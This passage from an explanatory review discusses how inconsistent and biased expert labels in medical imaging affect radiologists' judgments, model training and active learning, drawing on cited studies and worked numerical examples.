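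The calculation assumes that the cues are independent and equally informative and that all experts are alike, none of which is realistic. Litvinova and colleagues argue that relaxing these assumptions would change the numbers but not the direction of the predictions. They tested the predictions on two sets of repeated readings:

- **Mammograms.** 102 radiologists decided whether to recall women for further tests and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Three to nine months later they unknowingly saw some of the same mammograms again, and the median radiologist changed 21% of the decisions.
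- **Spine X-rays.** Thirteen radiologists and chiropractors judged whether each of 300 images showed a serious abnormality and marked their confidence as low or high. Three months later, they changed a median of 13% of their diagnoses.

In both sets, experts were less confident about the images on which their colleagues disagreed, and more likely to change their answers on them, even though they did not know what their colleagues had answered. The rate of changed answers varied much more between images than between experts, so replacing the least consistent experts would have removed only part of the inconsistency.

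The same pattern appeared when the majority was wrong, most clearly in the mammograms. The more radiologists shared a wrong answer, the more confidently they gave it and the more often they repeated it. All the repeated mammograms came from women without cancer, so the majority's errors were false alarms, and the results don't establish whether radiologists are equally confident when most of them miss a tumour. The evidence from the spine set was weaker because the majority was wrong in few of its cases.

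The researchers also tested a simple rule of keeping the more confident answer when an expert gives two conflicting ones. This was more accurate than picking one at random. The theory predicted that the rule would backfire on wicked cases, but on those it was about as accurate as the expert's first answer.

Low confidence is a useful warning that an expert might answer differently next time and that colleagues might disagree. But experts can also be confident when making a mistake that most of their colleagues would make. Giving confident answers more weight when combining labels, or choosing the expert who claims the highest accuracy, can therefore reinforce a shared error.

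### When experts see a model's prediction

Many hospitals now show radiologists a model's prediction alongside the image. In principle, this extra information can only improve the judgment of a radiologist who uses it correctly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps in practice, with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each finding from the X-ray alone, or with the model's prediction, the patient's history, or both.

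The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their probabilities moved 18.3% closer to the model's. The predictions helped when the radiologist was unsure or when the model was confident that a finding was absent. They reduced accuracy when the radiologist was already confident that the finding was absent or when the model was uncertain. Seeing the patient's history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%.

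Agarwal and colleagues trace the lost benefit to two mistakes, which are easiest to follow in odds. The odds of a finding are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4. An ideal reasoner multiplies their own odds by the strength of the new evidence, which is the same as adding logarithms. The formula that best fitted the radiologists' answers gave each part a weight:

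log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(strength of the model's evidence) + 0.88 × log(radiologist's own odds)

An ideal reasoner would set both weights to 1, so the radiologists gave the model far too little weight. For example, if a radiologist thinks pneumonia is 50% likely and sees a prediction that should raise this to 90%, a weight of 0.26 raises it only to about 64%.

The second mistake was to treat the prediction as independent evidence, even though it came from the same X-ray. Suppose a finding occurs in 10% of patients, and a faint shadow has led a radiologist to put its chance at 50%. The model gives 30%, which probably already reflects the shadow. If images with such a shadow usually get a higher prediction, 30% is a reason for the radiologist to lower the estimate. Someone who makes both mistakes would instead compare 30% with the 10% base rate, take it as evidence for the finding, and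 raise the estimate to about 59%.

The radiologists' answers fitted this account. When the model's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher probabilities after seeing the prediction than without it, whereas an ideal reasoner would have given lower ones. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, hospitals would do best to give most cases either to a radiologist working alone or to the model alone. However, the deferral system of Sun, Strong and Noble did best when it could call on a radiologist who had seen the model's output. Their system used a composite of many radiologists' readings, which may explain part of the difference.

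Individual radiologists also differed widely from the averages, and 48% did improve with the model's help. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used Collab-CXR, the public dataset from the same experiment, to examine who gained. Across fifteen findings, the 227 radiologists' average accuracy rose from 90.1% without the model to 90.6% with it.

Less accurate radiologists had more room to improve and, unsurprisingly, gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy also gained more. A calibration score one standard deviation higher was associated with an extra gain of about 0.5 percentage points. Better-calibrated radiologists may be better at judging when to rely on the model, but this association does not establish that calibration caused the extra gain.

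The calibration result was also fragile. It was no longer statistically significant when Martin used another common measure of calibration, or analyzed only readings made with the patient's history. The link with lower accuracy held in both cases.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls, in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with markings from AI software and once without. In half the scans, the software had wrongly marked at least one normal vessel as an aneurysm.

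These false alarms had more effect on less experienced readers. The three least experienced readers said that an aneurysm was "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 ratings of the wrongly marked vessels without the software, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the three moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the three most experienced. But the software also helped the least experienced readers find real aneurysms, raising the share they found from 69% to 100%.

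Over-reliance can be consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists give a model too little weight. A reader who moves slightly towards every prediction will underuse the good ones and still be misled by the bad ones. The readers in the two studies also differed in experience. Agarwal and colleagues recruited practising radiologists, whereas the strongest effect in Kim and colleagues' study came from three trainees with at most a year of experience reading brain scans.

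A model's output can change readers' confidence even when they keep the same answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents assessed mammograms of 223 breasts. They assigned each breast to one of five categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale from normal to highly suspicious, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they reassessed the same mammograms, this time seeing a model's output and their own first answers.

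The residents changed the category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%, raising it in 16.7% and lowering it in 2.6%. In the 325 readings where only their confidence changed, they usually said they trusted the software over their first judgment (83.4%) and rarely said it had pointed out something they had missed (5.5%).

The residents' accuracy rose much less clearly. The share of their readings that matched the category chosen by two experts rose from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that chance could explain. Of the changes residents made to their categories, 60.6% moved closer to the experts' choice and 37.0% moved further away. However, residents recognised 82.3% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for a possible biopsy, up from 72.0%.

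Cîrlig and colleagues had no group that reread the mammograms without the software, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the images again.

### Labels from experts who have seen the model's output

Developers often save time by having experts correct a model's answers instead of labelling images from scratch. The resulting labels are not independent evidence about the model, because its errors have influenced them.

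Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about 1,000 X-rays and gets 100 wrong. A radiologist who hasn't seen its answers labels the other 900 correctly and 90 of these 100. Measured against those labels, the model appears to be right on 91% of the images, close to its true accuracy of 90%. If the radiologist instead sees the model's answers first and accepts 30 more of its errors, the model appears to be right on 94%, although it has not improved. Developers who train the next version on this second set of labels will train it to repeat 40 of the model's mistakes.

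In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists' answers moved closer to the model's but no closer on average to those of the five specialists who set the reference standard. A developer who judged the model by its agreement with these radiologists would have seen it appear to improve when it had not.

Hiring more readers does not remove the problem if they all see the same model output. Their errors tend to go in the same direction, so a majority vote can preserve them. The readers also agree with one another more than they would have independently, and this agreement, along with their higher confidence ratings, makes the labels look more reliable than they are. If the residents in the mammography study had been labelling training data, weighting labels by confidence would have favoured many that the residents were confident in only because a model's output matched their answer.

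An expert's label may not reflect what the expert believes. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said that, for legal reasons, they would feel obliged to follow up a finding marked by the software even if they doubted it was real.

The simplest safeguard is to record the expert's answer before showing the model's prediction and keep that first answer for testing the model. The mammography study did this in its first session, as did Agarwal and colleagues for one group of radiologists. The expert can still revise the answer afterwards for the patient's benefit, and comparing the two answers shows how much the model influenced the change.

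Predictions can cause trouble even when they don't come from software. Aiyer and colleagues found that doctors struggled to ignore a diagnosis suggested early on and considered fewer alternatives after hearing one. A colleague's label or a referral note could therefore influence an expert's answer in much the same way.

### Training experts to be better calibrated

Doctors seldom learn whether their diagnoses were right, and many assume they were if they hear nothing. Regular feedback might therefore improve calibration. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Dutch medical students at the start of their hospital placements. Each student diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. Some received no feedback, some were told whether each diagnosis was right, and some were given the correct diagnosis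 with an explanation. The 116 who finished then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

| Feedback | Accuracy | Confidence (out of 10) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5.7 | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 6.4 | 0.12 |
| Correct diagnosis with an explanation | 68% | 6.4 | 0.19 |

The researchers measured calibration with R², here the share of the variation in accuracy explained by confidence. Feedback raised R², but even a value of 0.19 leaves most of the variation in accuracy unexplained. A constant gap between confidence and accuracy, such as everyone being 20 points too confident, also does not affect R².

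Judging by the averages, most of the change seems to have come from better diagnosis. Without feedback, the students' confidence was about 8 points above their accuracy. With explanations, it was about 4 points below, because accuracy had risen by 19 points and confidence by only 6 or 7. Staal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the students became better at judging their own answers or only better at reading X-rays.

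Feedback did not improve calibration on the difficult X-rays, where R² stayed at 0.01 or 0.02 in every group. Only two of the ten test images were difficult, so this is weak evidence. The test came straight after the training, so it cannot show how long the benefits last. It also cannot show whether experienced radiologists would gain as much.

Another approach is to make experts argue against their first answer. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019), 61 final-year medical students in Brazil diagnosed skin conditions from twelve photographs. One group then listed the features for and against their diagnosis, named two alternatives and did the same for each. The other group spent the time looking for medical terms in a word puzzle. Both groups then gave a final diagnosis.

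The students who reflected were right on 49.7% of their final diagnoses, compared with 38.4% for the others. Some of this gap existed from the start, since their first answers were more accurate (46.0% against 40.5%). Reflection had no clear effect on overall calibration. The students who reflected were overconfident by 15 points and the others by 20, a difference that could be due to chance.

Overconfidence was concentrated in the six harder photographs, where it was 37 points with reflection and 35 without. Costa Filho and colleagues chose these six afterwards because the students had most often got them wrong, which exaggerates the contrast with the easier photographs. A student who gives 60% confidence on each of ten photographs and gets six right is perfectly calibrated, but will look 60 points overconfident if a researcher picks out the four errors and calls them the hard cases. The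 internists in the earlier experiment faced cases whose difficulty other researchers had already established, so the evidence that they were overconfident on the harder ones is more convincing.

Aiyer and colleagues' review found mixed results for such training. One method that required doctors to consider alternatives improved both accuracy and calibration, but general instructions to reflect and educational courses did not seem to improve either. For developers who collect labels, giving experts practice images with known answers would probably help more than asking them to think harder, at least with beginners. Developers could also use these images to measure how each expert's confidence relates to their accuracy, then correct the confidence ratings themselves instead of training the expert to give better ones.

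### Calibration against an imperfect reference standard

To measure calibration, researchers need a reference standard for which answers are right, and any errors in that standard carry over to the score. Suppose a reader gives 80% confidence on every image and is right on 80% of them. If the reference standard for a yes-or-no question is wrong on a random 10% of images, the reader will match it on only 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and so will look overconfident by 6 percentage points despite being perfectly calibrated.

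Shared errors have the opposite effect. If the reference standard shares half of the reader's errors and makes no others, the reader matches it on 90% of the images and looks underconfident. A panel of experts with the same training as the reader could easily produce this result.

Most of the imaging studies rely on other experts' opinions in this way. Wang and colleagues used radiologists' reports on CT scans, and Cîrlig and colleagues used the agreed judgment of two breast radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues averaged the probabilities given by five chest specialists and counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%. Their main results held under several other definitions, including a 30% threshold and one that kept only clear-cut cases. These checks make it less likely that borderline images produced the results, but they cannot detect an error that all five specialists share.

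Litvinova and colleagues could be more certain of the right answers because the women whose mammograms they used had remained free of cancer for at least two years. Such follow-up is slow, and for some findings no definitive test exists. Twenty of the 77 studies in Aiyer and colleagues' review did not measure or report accuracy, mostly because they used situations with no established right answer, such as the care of real patients. Written cases have answers fixed in advance, but doctors may behave differently in practice. In one study in the review, nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

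## What does a model learn from inconsistent expert labels?

A model trained on experts' labels learns to predict how an expert would label an image, which may differ from what the image shows. The damage from wrong labels depends less on their number than on whether the errors are random or systematic. With enough images, a model can be accurate despite many random errors, but it learns to repeat systematic ones.

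### Random errors

Take all the images that look much like a given X-ray, and let p be the share of them that truly show pneumonia. Suppose each label flips at random with probability r, which is below one half. An image then gets a positive label if it shows pneumonia and its label does not flip, or if it is clear and its label does:

chance of a positive label = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = (1 − 2r)p + r

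If p is exactly one half, the chance of a positive label is also one half, whatever the value of r. Otherwise, the chance of a positive label is on the same side of one half as p. A model that learns this chance and calls an image positive when the chance exceeds one half therefore makes the same decisions as a model trained on perfect labels. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (Novello and Tonello, 2025) proves that this holds for training with cross-entropy, the standard objective for classifiers, although many earlier papers had stated the opposite.

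Flipped labels make the model's probabilities wrong. If 20% of labels are flipped, the model gives a 74% probability of pneumonia to an image whose true probability is 90%, and 26% to one whose true probability is 10%. A developer who knows the flip rate, r, can recover the true probability by subtracting r from the model's output and dividing the result by 1 − 2r.

Random flips also make it harder to tell good models from bad ones. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows that when labels are flipped at a rate of r, a model with a true error rate of e disagrees with them at a rate of r + (1 − 2r)e. With 20% flips, two models that are wrong on 10% and 15% of images disagree with the labels on 26% and 29%. The better model's lead shrinks from five percentage points to three, so developers need more images to detect it. The number of labels that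 guarantees a good choice grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2r)², so it is 16 times as large at a flip rate of 40% as at 10%.

### Errors that lean one way

Now return to the reader who misses 30% of pneumonias and over-calls 5% of clear images. The chance of a positive label is

0.70p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.65p + 0.05

The chance that this reader labels an image positive reaches one half when 0.65p = 0.45, or p ≈ 0.69. A model trained on the reader's labels will therefore call an image positive only when pneumonia is more than about 69% likely. If 60 of 100 similar images show pneumonia, the reader labels about 44 positive, so the model calls all 100 clear and misses all 60 cases.

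The model still ranks the images correctly, because a higher p always means a higher chance of a positive label. Developers can therefore correct its decisions by moving the cut-off. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) gives the right cut-off on the model's output as (1 − miss rate + over-call rate)/2. For this reader it is (1 − 0.30 + 0.05)/2, or 37.5%.

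To use this formula, developers need the reader's error rates. Menon and colleagues show that developers can sometimes estimate these rates from the model's outputs. An image that certainly shows pneumonia should get an output of 70%, and one that is certainly clear should get 5%, so developers can work out both rates from the highest and lowest outputs. The method assumes that the reader misses obvious pneumonias as often as faint ones, which few radiologists would do.

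### Errors that depend on the image

Experts make more mistakes on some images than on others. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that the 50% decision rule also holds in this case if each image's flip rate is below one half and is the same in both directions. Any other cut-off shifts by an amount that depends on the image's flip rate.

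Uneven error rates in expert labels are a problem in medicine, where missing a disease often does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a hospital wants to flag every X-ray with more than a 20% chance of pneumonia. If experts mislabel 5% of sharp images and 30% of blurry ones, a model trained on their labels would need a cut-off of 23% for sharp images and 38% for blurry ones. Using 23% for all images would flag too many blurry ones, and using 38% would miss pneumonias on sharp ones.

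The rule fails completely on images that experts get wrong more than half the time, such as the "wicked" mammograms in Litvinova and colleagues' study. The most common label for these images is wrong, and a model that learns the labels well will repeat the error.

All these results also assume a suitable model and enough data. According to Menon and colleagues' 2016 paper, Long and Servedio showed in 2008 that some standard methods for training simple linear models can produce models that do little better than guessing, even when labels flip purely at random. Large neural networks, by contrast, are flexible enough to memorise individual wrong labels, especially when they have few images to learn from.

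### Eleven consultants, eleven models

Sylolypavan and colleagues studied real experts, eleven intensive-care consultants who had graded the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). The consultants' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383. The researchers trained a separate random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on each consultant's grades.

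They then ran all eleven models on 2,600 records from a Swiss hospital. Half came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died. The models agreed with each other even less than the consultants had. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.236, and kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48.

The models reproduced individual consultants' grading habits. One consultant gave the grade E to 10.0% of the training records and another to 1.7%. The models trained on their grades gave it to 11.2% and 1.5% of the Swiss records, respectively. A patient's predicted severity therefore depended partly on whose grades the developers had used.

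A common remedy is to train one model on the majority grade for each record. Sylolypavan and colleagues compared this with a majority vote among only the consultants whose grades were "learnable". To measure learnability, they trained a model on each consultant's grades for four-fifths of the records and tested how well it predicted that consultant's grades for the rest. The eleven consultants scored between 0.50 and 0.77, and the selective vote included only those above 0.7.

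To score the models on the Swiss records, the researchers counted A as a prediction of discharge and E as a prediction of death. The model trained on everyone's majority vote classified 25.4% of the records correctly. The one trained on the selective vote classified 43.8% correctly, more than almost all the individual consultants' models.

The researchers conclude that developers should check learnability before combining experts' grades. The evidence for this is weak, partly because the training set was small. The consultant who gave 1.7% of the records an E had used that grade only once, so that consultant's model had one example of a dying patient to learn from. Learnable grades are also not necessarily good ones, since a model could perfectly learn the grades of a consultant who gave every patient a C.

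The scoring may also explain much of the gap between the two votes. Scoring against discharge and death avoids relying on another expert's opinion, but the consultants had graded how ill patients were, not whether they would be discharged or die within the hour. A model got no credit for grading a dying patient D instead of E. Majority voting can make extreme grades rarer, since a record gets an E only if E wins the vote. This would lower the score even if the model ranked patients well.

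A second test supports this explanation. The researchers averaged each model's predictions over a patient's last five hours and tried both strict and lenient cut-offs. The lenient ones counted any average up to the middle grade as a prediction of discharge. With these, every model did better and the selective vote was only slightly ahead.

The correlation between how learnable a consultant's grades were and how accurate the resulting model was also reversed, from 0.51 in the first test to −0.51 under the lenient cut-offs. With only eleven models, either figure could be due to chance. The study is much better evidence that models inherit their experts' disagreements than that learnability identifies the best experts.

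### Simulated errors in chest X-rays

Nobody knows the true severity of the Glasgow patients, so the study cannot separate random errors from systematic ones. Researchers can separate them by adding errors to labels they trust. In *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023) used 1,000 chest X-rays of children, half with pneumonia and half without. They changed between 5% and 25% of the labels, either in both directions, only from clear to pneumonia, or only from pneumonia to clear. They then trained models on the changed labels and tested them on images with the original labels.

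They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random one without. The standard model's AUC ranged from 65% to 79% and generally fell as errors increased. The researchers also trained a second version with a penalty for giving different outputs for two randomly flipped copies of the same image, which discourages memorisation. Its AUC stayed between 75% and 84%. But the researchers report tuning the penalty's strength on correctly labelled images, which developers may not have.

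The study found no evidence that one-sided errors lowered the AUC faster than random ones. One-sided errors could still be more harmful, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks images, and these errors mainly shift the cut-off. At the highest error level, half of the clear images were labelled as pneumonia. If p is the chance that an image shows pneumonia, the chance of a positive label was then 0.5p + 0.5, which is at least 0.5 for every image. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly could have the same AUC as one trained on perfect labels and still call every image positive at a cut-off of 0.5.

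The simulation also spread each kind of error randomly across the images, whereas real readers tend to make mistakes on particular images. Hibi and colleagues consider a bias shared by all readers "near impossible" to correct during training.

### Errors in outlines

For models that trace organs or tumours, a random error is an outline that is sometimes too large and sometimes too small. In *Importance of the Quality of Annotation*, LaBella, Kop and colleagues (2026) started with one urologist's outlines of the prostate on 119 MRI scans. On each slice of the 72 training scans, they expanded the outline, shrank it or left it unchanged, with equal probability. They made ten altered training sets this way, with changes of 1 mm to 10 mm, and trained one model on each.

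| Size of change | Overlap between altered outlines (Dice) | Model's overlap with the urologist's outlines (Dice) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.917 |
| 3 mm | 0.89 | 0.911 |
| 5 mm | 0.81 | 0.903 |
| 7 mm | 0.74 | 0.897 |
| 10 mm | 0.65 | 0.856 |

The first Dice column compares different random alterations of the same outline, as if several careless experts had drawn it. At 10 mm, the altered outlines matched one another much less closely than the model's outlines matched the urologist's. The model had largely averaged out the errors, even though it was trained on only one altered outline per scan.

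LaBella and colleagues conclude that variation of up to 5 mm in prostate outlines does little harm, because the drop in performance was statistically significant only from 6 mm upwards. But they tested on just 24 scans and trained one model per level, and the 7 mm model scored higher than the 6 mm one (0.897 against 0.884). The results fit a gradual decline at least as well as a threshold at 5 mm. They also don't apply to an expert who always draws the prostate 5 mm too large, because the study varied the outlines in both directions.

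Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, compared random and consistent errors in outlines of brain tumours. Warping the outlines at random, even by unrealistic amounts, lowered Dice scores by only 4–6%. Shifting every outline by 5 pixels lowered them by about 10%, and a 30-pixel shift roughly halved them for three of the four models. However, the comparison understates the harm from random errors. The researchers drew a new random warp each time a model saw an image, so the model could average over many versions of one outline, whereas an expert's mistake usually stays the same throughout training.

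Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, avoided this problem by adding errors to heart ultrasound labels before training. Random errors again had little effect, but errors that consistently shrank the outlines or merged two parts of the heart did more damage.

Some consistent errors were less harmful. Islam and colleagues' model still did reasonably well when many training outlines were missing part of the same heart chamber. Vorontsov and Kadoury found that removing the left side of every tumour from the labels lowered Dice scores by only 5–8%. A model may be able to fill in a missing part that looks like the part it has learned to mark, but neither study tested this explanation.

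### Imperfect labels in very large datasets

Experts cannot outline every organ by hand in the largest collections of scans. *Good Enough?* (Jaus, Marinov and colleagues, 2026) estimates that outlining one such collection would take a radiologist more than 12,000 hours, even at ten minutes per structure. Developers therefore let software draw the outlines and ask experts to correct some of them. Jaus and colleagues tested how much the remaining errors matter.

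Jaus and colleagues took four collections of 100 to 5,200 abdominal CT scans each and replaced the labels with outlines from seven models of varying quality. They trained the same type of network on each version and tested it against the original labels. Better labels generally produced better networks, but the gains shrank as the labels approached the originals. In the largest collection the gains levelled off early, which the researchers take as a sign that more data can compensate for imperfect labels.

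The collections also differed in organs and sources, so size may not be the whole explanation. The original labels in the largest collection were mostly software outlines that experts had partly corrected. The test would not detect any errors that those labels share with the new outlines.

Label quality mattered much less for pre-training, in which a network learns from a large dataset before training further on a smaller, more accurate one. In the largest collection, the worst outlines had an average Dice score of only 0.39 against the originals. Networks pre-trained on the worst outlines still performed about as well as those pre-trained on much better ones, and better than networks without pre-training. The second round of training apparently corrected errors from the first, so experts' time may be better spent on the smaller dataset.

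These errors came from models, and experts' errors may be distributed differently. The second round also depends on accurate labels. If the same experts label both datasets, any bias they share will be in both.

### When more labels help

More labels help when errors are random, because the correct answer gradually wins out. Take images with a 60% chance of showing pneumonia, for which "positive" is the better call. With 20% random flips, each has a 56% chance of a positive label. With the reader who misses 30% of pneumonias and over-calls 5% of clear images, the chance is 44%. The table shows how likely it is that most of the labels on such images are positive:

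| Number of labelled images | 20% random flips | One-sided reader |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | Less than 0.1% |

With 100 labels, chance occasionally rescues a model trained on the one-sided reader's labels. With 1,000, it almost never does.

Adding different readers can help when adding more images does not. Suppose a second reader has the opposite habit, missing 5% of pneumonias and over-calling 30% of clear images. If each reader labels a random half of the images, the miss rate and the over-call rate both average 17.5%. The combined errors then have the same effect on the model as random label flips, and the correct cut-off returns to 50%.

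Training on labels from several readers cancels out their individual biases only if those biases balance and the images are divided among the readers at random. If each reader labels the scans from a different hospital, the model may learn to flag too few abnormalities at one hospital and too many at another. Adding readers doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as a habit of leaving out the same part of a tumour.

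Random errors can also be more common in some groups of patients. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cites a study of chest X-ray collections in which the oldest patients had the noisiest labels. A dataset that is large enough overall may still have too few older patients to make up for the extra noise.

Software can find and repair some wrong labels, but mainly when most of the others are right. Islam and colleagues flagged outlines that had an unusual effect on training and replaced them with the model's own predictions. When an eighth of the outlines were missing part of the same heart chamber, this raised the faulty labels' average Dice score from 0.68 to 0.94. When half of the outlines had this error, the score reached only 0.69. The error was no longer unusual at that rate, and the model had probably learned it.

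More elaborate methods have similar limits. Ma and colleagues tested ten methods for learning from noisy labels on seven collections of medical images, and the methods performed substantially worse when errors were frequent or came from real annotation. Several treat images that are hard to fit as probably mislabelled. Images of rare diseases can also be hard to fit, so these methods may discard correct labels that are particularly important for training.

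Before paying for more labels, developers can check a random sample of the existing ones for errors that tend to go in the same direction. Hibi and colleagues recommend having the readers agree on answers for such a sample and testing the model against those answers. This can expose one reader's bias, but developers need evidence from outside the group, such as biopsies or patients' later health, to find a bias that all the readers share.

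## Why do unreliable answers hurt a learner that chooses its own questions?

In active learning, each answer affects which case the system asks about next. A wrong label can therefore teach the model something false and also lead it to ask about less useful cases later. Active learners also tend to ask about the cases that experts find hardest.

### Searching for a threshold

Suppose a developer has sorted 1,000 chest X-rays from least to most suspicious and wants to find the point where the right answer changes from "clear" to "pneumonia". The system asks a radiologist about the middle image. If the answer is "pneumonia", the threshold is in the lower half, so the system discards the upper half and asks about the middle of the rest. Each answer halves the number of candidates, so ten correct answers are enough (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Locating the threshold as precisely from randomly chosen images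 would take most of the 1,000 labels.

Suppose each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. All ten are right only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. A single early mistake can cause a large error because the search never returns to the half it discarded. If the true threshold is at image 300 and the radiologist wrongly calls image 500 clear, the system searches only above 500. Even if every later answer is right, it places the threshold just above 500 and misclassifies about 200 images. One wrong label among several hundred randomly chosen images would hardly move the threshold.

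The obvious remedy is to ask several times at each step and take the majority answer. If each of k independent answers is wrong with probability r, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how often the majority is wrong:

chance of a wrong majority ≤ exp(−2k(1/2 − r)²)

With r = 0.2 and k = 30, the limit is exp(−5.4), or about 0.45%. Over ten steps, the chance of any mistake is then at most 4.5%, but the search takes 300 answers instead of 10. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound, and an exact calculation shows that 15 answers per step are enough to meet the same 0.45% limit.

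Random errors therefore make the search slower, but it still works. A million sorted images would need 20 steps of 34 answers each, or 680 answers in all, which is less than 0.1% of the pool. Developers can reduce this number further by stopping each step as soon as one answer is clearly ahead.

### When repeated answers share an error

The calculation assumes that repeated answers about the same image are independent. *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from the "persistent" case, in which asking about the same example again brings the same response, and describes persistent answers as much less understood and harder to deal with. If a radiologist's mistakes are fully persistent, thirty answers about one image give no more information than one, and the chance of getting all ten steps right falls back to 11%.

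Asking thirty different radiologists helps only with errors they do not share. Suppose that on 10% of images, a misleading feature causes most radiologists to make the same mistake. The majority is then right at all ten steps only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), no matter how many radiologists the system asks. The radiologists' confidence would not help identify these images, since it tends to follow the consensus even when the consensus is wrong.

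Asking about several neighbouring images can help, because the feature that misleads experts on one may be missing from another. This works best early in the search, when the system can choose images that are some distance apart but on the same side of the threshold. It works less well near the end, when only a few candidates remain and most are hard to judge.

### Why active learners ask about hard cases

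Uncertainty sampling, a common selection rule, picks the cases for which the model's predicted probability is closest to 50%. At first, many of these may be easy for an expert, because the model has seen too few examples to recognise even obvious pneumonia. As the model improves, more of the selected cases are borderline, such as thin melanomas, where experts err and disagree most.

A threshold search has the same problem, because its last questions are always about cases close to the threshold. Hoeffding's inequality shows how quickly the cost rises as answers there approach a coin toss:

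| Chance that an answer is wrong | Answers needed to keep the risk of a wrong majority below 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 30 |
| 40% | 265 |
| 45% | 1,060 |
| 49% | About 26,500 |

A training set that the learner selects can also contain many more wrong labels than a random one. Suppose that 20% of a hospital's images are borderline, and that experts mislabel 40% of those but only 5% of the rest. They would mislabel 12% of a random sample. If the learner fills 80% of its training set with borderline images, they will mislabel 33% of the set, even though they are no less careful. A developer who had measured the experts' error rate on random images would badly underestimate how many of the training labels are wrong.

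### Lack of data and ambiguity

A model can give a probability of 50% for two reasons. It may have seen few similar images, so more labels could move the probability towards 0% or 100%. Or it may have seen many, about half of them labelled positive, so another label will change almost nothing. Researchers call uncertainty from a lack of data epistemic and uncertainty from ambiguity in the case aleatoric.

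Suppose a model has learned from two X-rays of patients with a rare implant, one labelled "pneumonia" and one "clear". It estimates a pneumonia rate of 50% for these patients, with a standard error of about 35 percentage points, so the true rate could be almost anything. The model has also learned from 100 images of a common type of faint shadow, 50 of them labelled "pneumonia". Its estimate is again 50%, but the standard error is only 5 points. Uncertainty sampling ranks the two types of image equally, although a label for an implant patient would be far more informative.

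More labels reduce only the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. Resolving a faint shadow takes better evidence, such as a CT scan. Developers can check which kind of uncertainty an image has by training several models on different samples of the labels. If the models give very different probabilities for the image, more labels should help, but if they all give about 50%, the image is probably ambiguous.

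*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, by Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, presents an algorithm that uses this distinction to decide when to query the expert. The algorithm calculates the margin, which is the leading answer's lead over the runner-up, and how much the prediction could change across the models that still fit the earlier answers. Roughly, it queries the expert only if such a change could overturn the lead. If "pneumonia" leads by 10 points, the algorithm queries the expert when the plausible models differ by 15 points but not when they differ by 3.

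Under this rule, the algorithm still asks about ambiguous cases, because even a small remaining doubt could overturn a true margin that is close to zero. Sekhari and colleagues' limit on the number of questions therefore includes a term for how many cases have a small margin.

### How many extra questions noise requires

Theorists usually measure a learner by its excess error, which is how much more often it is wrong than the best available rule. They then ask how many labels the learner needs to bring its excess error below a target. That number depends on where the expert's errors fall.

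Under **bounded noise**, also called Massart noise, the chance of a wrong label never rises above some limit b that is below one half, so even the hardest image gets the right label clearly more often than the wrong one. Castro and Nowak explain in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* that the most likely label changes abruptly at the threshold, which gives an active learner almost as strong a clue as perfect answers would. According to Hanneke and Yang's *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2015), the number of labels needed to find a threshold grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2b)². This factor is about 3 when b is 20%, 25 when it is 40% and 100 when it is 45%.

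Active learning helps more with some kinds of rule than others, even when the answers are perfect. If the positive cases form a narrow band in the middle of the range, a negative answer reveals little about where the band is. The system may have to ask about points across almost the whole range, just as it would with random selection.

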